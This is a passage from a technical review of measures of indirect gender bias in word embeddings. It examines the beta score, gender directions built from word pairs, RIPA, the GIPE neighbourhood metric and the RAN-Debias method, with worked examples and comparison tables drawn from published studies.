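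Researchers could reduce this problem for occupations by using two groups of raters. One group would judge how similar the jobs' tasks are, using descriptions with the job titles and all signs of gender removed. The other would rate the gender stereotype of each title. Researchers could then check whether, among pairs of jobs with equally similar tasks, the embedding places those with matching stereotypes closer together. The average difference would estimate how much stereotype adds to similarity and provide an independent check on beta.

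BIRM would need labels for passages instead of pairs. If readers marked the gender of the person each passage describes, the score would no longer depend on words like "theorem". This would fix the geometry example but not the nurse example, where writers call a nurse gentle regardless of the nurse's gender.

Ecologists have dealt with a similar problem by recording the legitimate cause. In *Three-quarter Sibling Regression for Denoising Observational Data*, Shankar, Sheldon and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove the effect of moonlight from counts of moths at lamps. A bright moon lowers the counts of many species at once, but the seasons also make the numbers of different species rise and fall together. Half-sibling regression would remove some of this real seasonal pattern along with the moon's effect. So they first predicted each species' count from the time of year, then used the other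 species to correct only the variation that the time of year didn't explain.

In the moth example, the season corresponds to shared topic in an embedding, and the moon corresponds to stereotype. The moth correction works because the date is known and the species are assumed to have no common causes besides the season and the moon. Ratings of job tasks could replace the date, but it is harder to rule out other common causes for words. For example, nurses and receptionists often work in the same clinics, which could make the two words more similar than their tasks would predict even without a stereotype.

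## Whether a few word pairs can define gender association

Beta defines gender as a single direction in the embedding, derived from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he". Suppose "nurse" and "hairdresser" are close because writers describe both as warm and chatty. Beta attributes that closeness to gender only to the extent that it lies along the direction that separates "she" from "he". Gonen and Goldberg consider this definition too narrow, but there is a better defence of it than the one given in the 2016 paper.

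### A proof that projection works

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that removing the right directions from word vectors can be equivalent to training them on a corpus with no bias towards either word of the chosen pairs. The proof uses the fact that skip-gram and GloVe both implicitly factorise a table M, which has a row for each word and a column for each possible neighbour. In GloVe, the entries are logarithms of co-occurrence counts. In skip-gram, they measure how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, on a logarithmic scale and shifted by a constant. If the factorisation is exact, each entry is the inner product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector.

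Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if its entries for x and y are equal. "Door", for example, is unbiased with respect to "male" and "female" if it has the same value in both columns. The proof has four steps:

1. Write x_c and y_c for the vectors of x and y as neighbours. If the factorisation is exact, the two entries are equal if and only if w · (x_c − y_c) = 0.
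2. By an earlier lemma, if all the chosen pairs have the same difference vector, then every neighbour vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector.
3. It follows that w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y).
4. Let B be the span of the pair differences, meaning every vector that one can build by adding multiples of them. Subtracting from w its projection onto B leaves a vector at right angles to each difference x − y. The right-hand side in step 3 is then zero for every pair, so the word is unbiased.

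If the theorem applied to beta, beta would have a concrete meaning. The similarity of "receptionist" and "softball" after projection would be their similarity in an embedding trained on text that associates neither word more with "she" than with "he". Beta would then compare the two words' similarity in the real corpus with their similarity in that hypothetical one.

However, the theorem guarantees only equal entries for "she" and "he", which a vector of zeros would also achieve. Projection is the smallest change to w that makes them equal, but the other entries in the row, such as the one for "receptionist" with "softball", may not match what less biased writers would have produced. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that their definition does not separate acceptable associations from unacceptable ones, so it counts both "queen" and "nurse" as biased.

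### Where beta departs from the theorem

The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The software removes the whole span of the pair differences, not just their first principal component.
- It does not rescale the vectors to length 1 beforehand, because the table M cannot in general be rebuilt from rescaled vectors.
- The factorisation has no reconstruction error.
- All the pairs have the same difference vector, as the lemma requires.

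Beta meets neither of the first two, since g is a principal component and Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale every vector.

A two-dimensional example shows why the span matters. Suppose "she" minus "he" points along (0.87, 0.5) and "woman" minus "man" points along (0.87, −0.5), 60 degrees apart. Their first principal component, g, is (1, 0). Removing the g component from a word vector at (0.3, 0.2) leaves (0, 0.2), which projects to 0.10 on the first difference and −0.10 on the second. The word still leans female by one pair and male by the other, although its projection on g is now zero.

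An angle of 60 degrees is realistic. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found an average cosine of 0.5 between the difference vectors of the ten standard pairs in the Google News embedding, compared with 0.00 for differences between random words. The pairs' difference vectors are clearly related but far from parallel. If ten unit vectors had a cosine of exactly 0.5 between any two, 55% of their variance would lie along the first component and 45% along the other nine combined.

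The second condition affects beta only through the pairs. Beta compares two cosines, and neither depends on the lengths of the two words being compared. But rescaling "she" and "he" to the same length changes the direction of the difference between them. A word at right angles to the new difference has the same cosine with both pronouns, but if the original vector for "he" is 10% longer than the one for "she", the word's inner product with "he" is also 10% larger, so the word is still biased under the theorem. Such differences in length are likely when one word in a pair is more frequent than the other, because a vector's length is related to how often the word occurs.

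Both problems are easy to fix by computing beta with the full ten-dimensional span and taking the differences from the original vectors. The other two conditions cannot be met, because a table with many thousands of rows will not factorise exactly into vectors of 300 numbers, and an average cosine of 0.5 rules out identical differences. Identical differences would all lie on one line, so the span would be the same as the first component. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case and gives no bound on the error for embeddings that don't meet its conditions.

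### The reply to the clustering results

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the theorem is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that a clustering method could still separate hard-debiased words by their original gender leaning, because the theorem covers only the chosen pairs. If the software removes the difference between "man" and "woman", a word may still be closer to "policewoman" than to "policeman", because the difference between those two need not point the same way. Removing the differences between a handful of pairs therefore need not remove every trace of gender, which they suggest may explain the clusters.

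This reconciles the two results, but it also means accepting Gonen and Goldberg's main point. If a guarantee covers only the listed pairs, a zero projection on those pairs cannot show that an embedding is free of gender associations.

A longer list cannot completely solve the problem either. Each new pair can add a dimension to the span, so 300 pairs could fill the entire 300-dimensional space of the Google News embedding. Removing the span would then reduce every word vector to zero.

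Even removing all the directions in the standard ten pairs may do little to remove gender information. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), removing one to ten of the pairs' principal components from GloVe had no significant effect on how well a classifier could predict a word's gender leaning. Ravfogel and colleagues' earlier test of the ten difference vectors found a larger effect, but the removal was still far from complete.

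The 2022 paper then used R-LACE to learn a direction from thousands of labelled words. The method alternates between training a classifier to predict gender and adjusting the projection to make the classifier fail. Removing this one direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 50%. It also lowered the WEAT effect size for the association of gendered names with mathematics and art from 1.57 to 0.80. Removing the first component of the ten pairs lowered it only to 1.56.

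Removing one direction can therefore be enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering gender, but it is not the direction that the ten pairs give. The experiment has limits, since non-linear classifiers could still recover gender and the labels came from a gender direction. Even so, the result counts against treating g as the whole of gender in an embedding.

### What the projection measures

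Ethayarajh and colleagues also proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). RIPA is the inner product of a word's unnormalized vector with a unit vector b, which points along the difference between the vectors of a word pair or along the first principal component of several such differences. Because RIPA scores single words, it is an alternative to the gender projection, not to beta.

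The advantage of RIPA is that one can also calculate it from the text. For a single pair (x, y) and an exact factorisation in skip-gram, it is a multiple of

log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. Any difference between this value and the one in the embedding comes from the training algorithm.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared words' gender associations in Wikipedia text with those in skip-gram vectors trained on it, averaging over the ten standard word pairs. Negative values mean a female association. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 in the embedding, and "housekeeper" from −0.132 to −0.927. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it hardly changed, going from 0.125 to 0.119. The corpus values depend on two constants that the researchers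 had to estimate, so the contrast between the two groups of words is more reliable than the exact size of the increase.

They attribute the amplification to second-order similarity, which draws "nurse" towards "she" through their shared neighbours. This counts in beta's favour, because some of those neighbours are themselves neutral words with female associations, so a word's projection on g already includes some of its indirect gender association. The definition is narrow because it uses one direction, but the projection on that direction reflects more than direct co-occurrence with "she" and "he".

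The same paper also shows the value of a second direction. Hard debiasing needs a list of gender-specific words to leave alone, and the 2016 list included "wolf cub" but not "godfather". Instead of using a list, Ethayarajh and colleagues computed one direction from definitional pairs such as "man" and "woman", and another from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". They debiased a word only if it was more strongly associated with the stereotype direction.

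Among strongly gendered analogies, this preserved 94.9% of the appropriate ones and 36.7% of the biased ones. With the 2016 list, the figures were 16.5% and 80.0%, roughly the reverse of what debiasing should achieve. The comparison suggests that definition and stereotype lie along partly different directions. Beta uses only the definitional direction, although it is supposed to detect stereotype.

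### How scores change with the pair

The crowd tests in the 2016 paper already showed that the word pairs are not interchangeable, since accuracy on words gendered by definition ranged from 75% to 93% across pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues also had workers rate the gender stereotypes of occupations, and these ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the occupations' projections on the she–he direction.

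Zhang and colleagues used each of the ten pairs to label 320 professions in the Google News embedding as female or male. They measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.45 for ordinary gender projections, 0.42 for RIPA, and 0.29 for Gonen and Goldberg's measure based on neighbours, which also needs a gender direction to label the neighbours. With either projections or RIPA, only about a quarter of professions had the same label under all ten pairs. Under RIPA, for example, "surgeon" leans male with she–he but female with woman–man.

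Many occupations lean only slightly toward one gender, so a change of sign could be trivial. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted large changes, those of at least one standard deviation of the scores across about 48,000 common words. Switching from one word pair to another changed the score by at least this much for an average of 69% of professions with projections, 66% with RIPA and 71% with the neighbour measure.

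They also compared each pair with its capitalised form, such as "She" and "He", and tested whether each pair gave the expected gender for 58 words based on a psychological inventory of stereotyped traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". The table lists their kappa values for projections beside the crowd accuracies from 2016.

| Pair | Crowd words, definition | Crowd words, stereotype | Agreement with capitalised pair | Agreement on trait words |
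|---|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| her–his | 84% | 87% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| female–male | 84% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.01 |

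Half the pairs, including woman–man and girl–boy, are close to chance on the trait words, although those two did well on the crowd's stereotypical words. The crowd's words included concrete ones like "sewing" and "football". Zhang and colleagues suggest that writers may mention traits less often near words like "he" and "she". So a pair that works for sports and hobbies may miss stereotypes about character.

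Zhang and colleagues found that using king–queen instead of man–woman to compute RIPA reversed the direction of gender association for 91 of the 320 professions, or 28%. Ethayarajh and colleagues had written that this switch would have a negligible effect. Their claim depended on the vector difference between the two words being roughly the same for both pairs, which is evidently not true in this embedding.

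These results overstate the problem for beta, because g combines ten pairs and some of their peculiarities cancel out. If any two differences have a cosine of 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, but directions from two separate sets of ten such pairs would be only about 25 degrees apart. Switching sets might then change a typical word's gender projection by 0.02 or 0.03, assuming that the rest of its vector is unrelated to the change. That is still substantial compared with the average projection of 0.08 for occupations. Lowering the projections of both "receptionist" and "softball" by 0.025 would reduce their beta from 67% to about 55%, based on the projections and similarity estimated earlier.

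Real lists can differ by more than this, since researchers choose them for different purposes. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication study, took lists of female words from several papers, measured their similarity to "unpleasantness", and got highly inconsistent results across lists. A published beta should therefore come with its list of pairs and, ideally, the range of values that other reasonable lists produce.

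### How much the first component explains

Principal component analysis can check whether the pairs share one direction. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) projected a whole Wikipedia embedding onto the ten-dimensional space of the pair differences and measured how much the words varied in each direction. The variation dropped sharply after the first direction and then declined gradually, which the study interprets as "roughly one important gender direction". This supports the use of a single g, but the analysis was limited to the space that the pairs define, so it could not have found gender associations elsewhere.

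In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the exercise with GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the pair differences, just short of the Responsibly package's cut-off for defining a gender direction. The first five components accounted for nearly 80%, and the first ten for more than 93%.

They then removed the components one after another. Direct bias fell almost to zero after the first removal and stayed there. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, and no single removal changed it much. Each removal also moved the word vectors further from their original positions. Kresin and colleagues conclude that direct bias is concentrated in one direction, while the associations that WEAT measures are spread over many.

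The large drop in direct bias is not very informative, because removing the gender direction automatically brings direct bias to zero, just as hard debiasing does to beta. The WEAT result is more informative because WEAT does not depend on g. The WEAT result is consistent with both the theorem's restriction to the chosen pairs and Gonen and Goldberg's view that gender associations are distributed.

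It is a small study, however. It covers three static embeddings, does not state the number of pairs and shows the WEAT results only in graphs. (There must have been more than ten pairs, or the first ten components would explain 100% of the variance.)

WEAT, the test that seems to expose beta's limits, shares one of beta's weaknesses, which is sensitivity to the chosen words. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can find an association for a word that is unbiased by their definition if the two attribute words differ in frequency. WEAT is also easy to manipulate when the word sets are tiny. They showed that "door" is significantly more male than "curtain" if "masculine" and "feminine" represent gender, but significantly more female if "man" and "woman" do.

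### Gender directions in contextual models

In a contextual model, a word's vector depends on the sentence, so researchers must decide which vectors to compare. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, used ELMo, an early contextual model. They sampled sentences containing words like "he", replaced each word with the other word of its pair, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The first principal component of these differences again explained more of the variance than the other components, though its lead was smaller than in static embeddings.

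ELMo's direct bias for professions was 0.03, compared with 0.08 in Google News. Part of the gap may come from its larger vectors, because chance projections shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Recoverability tests gave mixed results. Clustering matched words' original gender leanings only 70.1% of the time, but a classifier reached 85.6%, and the share of stereotyped professions among a profession's neighbours had a correlation of 0.89 with its original bias. As in static embeddings, much gender information remained even though projections on the gender direction were small.

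Researchers have since applied the same method to large language models. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, used nine of the ten pairs, leaving out Mary–John because they wanted to study first names. They averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, half of them made by swapping the gendered words. The first component explained 32% to 42% of the variance in four models. To test it, they trained classifiers to predict the usual gender of 470 first names, using either the whole vector or only its projection on one direction:

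| Model | Whole vector | First component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

In three of the four models, a single number predicted gender about as well as the whole vector did, or better. This is the best evidence that a direction from a few pairs can work in current architectures. But the classifiers learned from only about 330 names, and each vector had thousands of coordinates, so the whole-vector scores probably understate how much gender information the vectors contain. First names are also much more explicitly gendered than words like "softball".

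Other recent experiments show that a single direction can control a model's next word and still leave out much of its information about gender. Simai and colleagues tried to switch the gender represented in Llama-2-7B's internal vectors by adding a fixed direction. The model then favoured words of the target gender in 92.6% of cases, but a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the change.

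Klein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 60 Dutch word pairs, and it separated female from male words with about 92% accuracy. The best single coordinate reached 77%, and leaving it out made almost no difference. This shows that no single coordinate captures gender, but they conclude that no single direction does. That doesn't follow, because a direction can combine all 768 coordinates, and their classifier uses one such direction.

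Their choice of words also shows that the standard list does not transfer easily to other languages. They left out the Dutch words "zij" (she), which also means "they", and "haar" (her), which also means "hair". Spanish and French pose another problem because every noun has a grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, so a gender direction could make two objects seem related by stereotype when they only take the same articles.

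In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) therefore estimated a separate direction for grammatical gender from nearly 6,000 nouns for objects in each language. Taking the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors worked better than training a classifier. The cleanest results came from short template sentences, which keep the topic constant.

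Researchers still use directions from a few word pairs despite these problems. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) averages the differences within five word pairs to score words in 12 language models, then combines the scores. Combining the scores reduces the influence of any one model, but all 12 scores still depend on the same five pairs.

None of these studies computes beta, and no published work seems to apply it to contextual models. One could average each word's vectors over many sentences, as An and colleagues did, and put the averages into the formula. The result would depend on the sentences chosen, since An and colleagues found that a name's gender projection shifts when the sentence mentions a stereotyped occupation. Contextual vectors also often share a large component, which raises the similarity of every pair. Higher similarity lowers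 beta, so a model could appear to have little indirect bias just because all its vectors are close together.

Beta would need a new definition for some models that compare whole texts. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) introduces one such model for matching jobs and skills, where the closeness of neutral terms could affect who gets hired. The model compares texts through the separate vectors of their tokens (words or pieces of words), so their similarity is not the cosine of two vectors. A sentence version of WEAT found significant associations between gender and occupations in the model, though not in every setting.

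## Counting gender-driven neighbours with beta

In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues accept Gonen and Goldberg's criticism that a debiased word often remains surrounded by words with the same stereotype, but they still use beta to decide whether gender explains each neighbour. They then combine the results for a whole vocabulary into one score, the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE), a kind of measure the 2016 paper did not include.

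Researchers still use Gonen and Goldberg's bias-by-neighbours measure, which also counts topical neighbours such as "physicist" for "chemist". *Shielded Representations* reports that its neural erasure method lowered the correlation between this measure and professions' original bias to 0.598, compared with 0.73 for INLP. GIPE should leave out most topical neighbours, because beta is low for pairs of words that have a lot in common besides gender.

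### Scoring a single word

The calculation starts with a gender-neutral word w and its 100 nearest neighbours, N(w). The word's proximity bias is the share of those neighbours whose beta with w exceeds a threshold θ:

η(w) = |{n in N(w) : β(w, n) > θ}| / 100

If 12 of the 100 neighbours exceed the threshold, η is 0.12.

Counting only near neighbours avoids beta's worst failures, because their similarity to w is well above zero. But high similarity also keeps beta low. Gender projections of 0.30 are as large as those of the most gendered occupations in the Google News embedding, yet two words with these projections and a similarity of 0.50 have a beta of only 10%. The thresholds therefore have to be low, and Kumar and colleagues use 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07.

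At a threshold of 0.03, a neighbour can count as gender-driven even if 97% of its similarity to w would remain without the gender direction g. η is therefore the share of neighbours that gender has brought at least slightly closer to w. *Second Order WinoBias* describes it far too strongly, as the share of words that are "close by solely due to a shared gender association".

### Why "sweetheart" links to "nurse"

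To combine the scores, Kumar and colleagues build a directed graph with an arrow from each word to each of its 100 nearest neighbours. In a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, the arrow from "sweetheart" to "nurse" has a beta above the threshold. A term of address and an occupation share little meaning, but both words have female associations, which make their vectors more similar. Wikipedia's biographies may contribute, since a man's article might mention that he married his childhood sweetheart or a nurse he met during the war, placing both words near "married" and "his".

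There is no arrow from "nurse" to "sweetheart" because at least 100 words, many of them medical, are closer to "nurse" than "sweetheart" is. "Sweetheart" has fewer close neighbours, so "nurse" is among its nearest 100. The similarity between the two words is the same in both directions, but its rank depends on how many other words are closer. "Nurse" therefore adds to the proximity bias of "sweetheart", but not the other way round.

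GIPE takes account of incoming arrows by giving each word a weight:

γ(w) = 1 + (incoming arrows with beta above θ) / (all incoming arrows)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when a word has no incoming arrows. The weight is 1 if no incoming arrow exceeds the threshold, and it approaches 2 if all of them do. GIPE is the weighted average of the words' scores:

GIPE = Σ γ(w) η(w) / Σ γ(w)

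### A three-word graph

This made-up example uses three words and one nearest neighbour per word. The gender projections are 0.25 for "nurse", 0.20 for "sweetheart" and −0.05 for "surgeon". The similarity is 0.40 between "nurse" and "sweetheart", 0.60 between "nurse" and "surgeon", and 0.20 between "sweetheart" and "surgeon". The beta formula gives 8% for "nurse" and "sweetheart" and −6% for "nurse" and "surgeon". The threshold is 0.05, or 5%.

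| Word | Nearest neighbour | Beta | η | Incoming arrows | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweetheart | nurse | 8% | 1 | none | 1 |
| nurse | surgeon | −6% | 0 | from sweetheart (8%) and surgeon (−6%) | 1.5 |
| surgeon | nurse | −6% | 0 | from nurse (−6%) | 1 |

GIPE is (1 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 3.5, or about 0.29. The unweighted average is 0.33, so the weighting lowers the score. It should raise it, because the extra weight on "nurse" is meant to reflect that word's part in the bias of "sweetheart". But a larger weight raises the average only when the word's η is above average, and "nurse" has an η of zero.

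Now suppose "nurse" and "surgeon" have a similarity of only 0.30. "Sweetheart" becomes the nearest neighbour of "nurse", so the arrow between those two words goes both ways. Both have an η of 1, with weights of 2 for "sweetheart" and 1.5 for "nurse". GIPE rises to 3.5 / 4.5, or 0.78, compared with an unweighted average of 0.67.

Real embeddings seem closer to the second case. *Second Order WinoBias* computed both averages for 64 stereotyped words, half of them occupations and half adjectives like "gentle" and "fussy". In ordinary GloVe, the unweighted average was 0.137 and GIPE was 0.184. Stereotyped words with many gender-driven neighbours also tend to be gender-driven neighbours of other words.

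### Using the original betas

If GIPE used only the hard-debiased vectors, it would be zero at any of these thresholds, because no neutral word has a positive beta after hard debiasing.

Kumar and colleagues avoid this by taking the neighbours from the debiased embedding and the betas from the original one. "Housekeeper" keeps its original beta with "nurse", so it still counts if it remains among the 100 nearest neighbours. The score falls only if words with lower original betas replace neighbours with high ones. Hard debiasing does not guarantee that replacement.

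Three of the paper's four authors later released the Fair Embedding Engine library, which includes GIPE. Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.metrics.gipe* takes the new embedding and, optionally, the original as separate inputs. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state which embedding the betas came from.

This solution makes GIPE usable as a test, but it conflicts with the meaning of beta. If "housekeeper" is still close to "nurse" after hard debiasing, beta's definition implies that something other than gender keeps them close, yet GIPE counts the pair in full. The count makes sense only if a high beta is a warning sign that two words that are close partly along g probably share stereotypes outside g too. That is plausible, and closer to Gonen and Goldberg's view than to Bolukbasi and colleagues'. To confirm it, people would have to judge whether the flagged pairs are stereotyped.

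### Repulsion, attraction and neutralisation

The same paper introduces a debiasing method, RAN-Debias, that moves words away from the neighbours that beta flags. For each neutral word with original vector w, it searches for a new vector w_d that minimises

F(w_d) = (1/8) F_r + (6/8) F_a + (1/8) F_n

The three terms are:

- Repulsion, F_r, is the average size of the cosine between w_d and the flagged neighbours, which are those among the original 100 nearest with a beta above 0.05.
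- Attraction, F_a = (1 − cos(w_d, w)) / 2, is zero if the word has not moved and grows as it moves away from its original position.
- Neutralisation, F_n, is the size of the cosine between w_d and g.

WEFE, another open-source library of bias measures and debiasing methods, implements the search by starting from the original vector, taking 300 small steps that reduce F, and rescaling the result to length 1. It replaces the vectors only after it has processed every word, so each word moves away from its neighbours' original positions.

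A simplified calculation shows how strong the repulsion is. Take a word with one flagged neighbour at a similarity of 0.50, or 60 degrees, and ignore neutralisation. Turning the word away from the neighbour by an angle φ gives

F = (1/8) cos(60° + φ) + (3/8)(1 − cos φ)

This is smallest at about 19 degrees, where the similarity to the neighbour's old position has fallen from 0.50 to 0.19. If the word has many flagged neighbours that also have similarities of 0.50 to one another, it moves less, and its average similarity to them falls to 0.39. If beta is 10%, only 0.05 of the original 0.50 similarity comes from gender. RAN-Debias removes at least twice that in both cases, so it uses beta to select which words to separate, but not to set how far apart they move.

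WEFE weights each term at one third by default, while the paper uses 1/8, 6/8 and 1/8. Equal weights would bring the similarity to zero in both versions of the example. Reproducing the published method with the library therefore requires setting the weights by hand.

### What happened to the neighbourhoods

Kumar and colleagues report these scores for GloVe at a threshold of 0.03:

| Embedding | GIPE |
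|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.115 |
| Hard-debiased | 0.069 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.142 |
| RAN-Debias | 0.040 |

Roughly 11 or 12 of a word's 100 nearest neighbours exceed the threshold in ordinary GloVe, compared with about 7 after hard debiasing and 4 after RAN-Debias. These counts are better evidence about hard debiasing than the ten words on the softball–football axis. They suggest that the 2016 method reduces indirect bias by about 40% on this measure but leaves most of it in place.

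GN-GloVe, which confines gender to one coordinate during training, scores higher than the undebiased embedding. *Second Order WinoBias* dropped that coordinate and still got 0.117, so GN-GloVe offers no improvement with or without it. That paper's scores for the other three embeddings match the original ones to within about 0.001.

When the researchers removed repulsion from RAN-Debias, it scored the same as hard debiasing, so the gain comes from repulsion. The formula for F accounts for the matching scores. The remaining two terms have weights of 6/8 and 1/8, and for any word with a gender projection below 1/3, their weighted sum is smallest when the word's vector is rotated until that projection is zero. This is the neutralising step of hard debiasing. For nearly all neutral words, RAN-Debias is therefore hard debiasing plus repulsion, apart from the equalising of gendered pairs.

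The neighbours of "nurse" show how differently the methods work. The table gives the ranks of two words among these neighbours, where 1 is the nearest.

| Neighbour of "nurse" | GloVe | Hard-debiased | GN-GloVe | RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| housekeeper | 29 | 54 | 28 | 152 |
| woman | 25 | 144 | 237 | 97 |

GN-GloVe moves "woman" far away but leaves "housekeeper" where it was, so it reduces direct bias without affecting this indirect association. Only RAN-Debias moves "housekeeper" out of the nearest 100 neighbours. With RAN-Debias, "woman" stays just inside the nearest 100, perhaps because many neutral words that were closer have moved away.

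Kumar and colleagues defend the method by showing that scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely fall. This rules out widespread damage, a real risk when an algorithm moves thousands of words, but it is weaker evidence about words like "nurse". A word without flagged neighbours undergoes only the neutralising step, which was already known to be nearly harmless. The average score could therefore hold steady even if the most stereotyped words lost much of their meaning.

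Kresin and colleagues measured neighbour stability, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that remain after debiasing. Measuring it only for neighbours below the beta threshold would be a more direct check of whether the method disturbs associations it was supposed to preserve.

### Sensitivity to the threshold

The threshold largely determines which words count. For two words with equal gender projections and a similarity of 0.50, beta exceeds 0.03 when the projections are above 0.17, 0.05 when they are above 0.22, and 0.07 when they are above 0.26. The highest threshold therefore picks up little besides the most gendered words, while the lowest also includes moderately gendered ones.

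The choice of threshold can also change which method looks better. On a second list of words, hard debiasing had a lower score than RAN-Debias at a threshold of 0.07. There is no standard threshold. The library's default is 0.05, while the main comparison in the 2020 paper uses 0.03. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) uses 0.05 when comparing GIPE with other measures and 0.03 when scoring a new embedding.

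When they released Fair Embedding Engine, Kumar and colleagues complained that articles often report different results for the same metric despite similar configurations. A shared library helps, but researchers would still need to report the threshold θ. Plotting GIPE against θ would be better than reporting any single value, since it would show whether one method performs best at every threshold.

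### Which neighbours the count gets wrong

Beta's narrow definition of gender carries over to GIPE. Suppose "nurse" has a gender projection of 0.25, "midwife" has 0.30 and their similarity is 0.60. Their beta is 5.3%, just enough for RAN-Debias to push them apart, although nurses and midwives do similar work. The objection about "chemist" and "physicist" therefore still applies whenever both words are strongly gendered.

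Shared stereotypes outside the gender direction g can also keep a pair from being counted. If they raised the similarity of "nurse" and "midwife" to 0.65, beta would fall to 0.042, below the threshold of 0.05.

The neighbours can also be gendered words. "Woman" is 25th on the original list for "nurse", and words like "woman" and "mother" tend to have a high beta with female-leaning occupations because their own projections are large. Closeness between "nurse" and "woman" is direct bias, but GIPE counts it in the same total as closeness between "nurse" and "housekeeper". Hard debiasing moves "woman" to 144th, so some of its 40% improvement probably comes from reducing direct bias. Counting only neutral neighbours would fix this without changing the formula.

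### Comparison with other measures

RAN-Debias has an advantage on GIPE because both rely on the same betas, computed from the same original vectors and the same g. *Second Order WinoBias* notes that the method lowers GIPE "by design". George and colleagues similarly describe it as dispersing words whose biases are "defined again by the original word embeddings". Still, the low score is not automatic, unlike the beta of zero after hard debiasing. New neighbours can also have high betas, and a threshold of 0.03 includes pairs with betas between 0.03 and 0.05, which the method does not target.

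Recoverability gives a very different ranking. *Second Order WinoBias* applied both kinds of test to the same embeddings, using the 1,500 most biased words for clustering and the 5,000 most biased for a non-linear classifier:

| Embedding | GIPE, all neutral words | GIPE, 64 stereotyped words | Clustering accuracy | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.115 | 0.184 | 99.8% | 100% |
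| Hard-debiased | 0.070 | 0.102 | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| GN-GloVe, gender coordinate dropped | 0.117 | 0.165 | 85.3% | 99.4% |
| RAN-Debias | 0.040 | 0.083 | 80.4% | 96.0% |
| INLP | 0.080 | 0.127 | 57.1% | 74.8% |

RAN-Debias has the lowest GIPE, but a classifier can still identify the original gender leaning of 96% of its words. INLP does best on both recoverability tests, but its GIPE is higher than that of hard debiasing. Evidently, a method can do well at either separating the flagged pairs or hiding gender from a classifier without doing well at the other.

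Part of INLP's poor score may be an artifact of the original betas. Two words with average projections of 0.08 have a beta of 0.6% if their original similarity was 0.50, but 5.8% if it was 0.10. INLP removes many directions, so it may bring together words that were originally dissimilar. GIPE would flag some of these new neighbours because their original similarity was low, even if neither word is strongly gendered.

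The stereotyped words have higher scores than the whole vocabulary in every row. This is only modest support for GIPE, because occupations and adjectives with strong stereotypes tend to have large gender projections, so a simple average of projections would probably show the same pattern.

*Unpacking Bias* (Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez, 2024) compared RAN-Debias with three other methods on six measures, including WEAT and RIPA but not GIPE. With the usual settings, hard debiasing came first on all six and RAN-Debias second. But all 40 gendered words used for scoring had also helped define the gender direction. After the researchers separated the two sets, gave every method the same word lists and restored the vectors' original lengths, hard debiasing led on only two measures and RAN-Debias on one. Most of the measures test direct associations with gendered words, which repulsion was not meant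 to reduce, so the results do not count against it. They show how much a ranking can depend on overlap between the words used to debias and those used to evaluate.

GIPE predicts one error outside the embedding somewhat better than three other bias measures do. Dawkins tested 16 embeddings in a system that tends to infer "he" from "person" more readily than it infers "she". The size of this error had a correlation of 0.43 with GIPE and 0.22 or less with direct bias, clustering and recoverability. With only 16 embeddings, a correlation of 0.43 could easily be due to chance.

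Dawkins also points out that GIPE and the recoverability tests use the standard one-dimensional gender direction, and suggests replacing it with several directions derived from first names. For GIPE, this would mean subtracting every name direction from both words before computing the second similarity in beta. The new score could include some of the neighbours that the current one misses, but it could also flag more pairs like "nurse" and "midwife".

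## Whether reducing indirect bias changes a system's decisions

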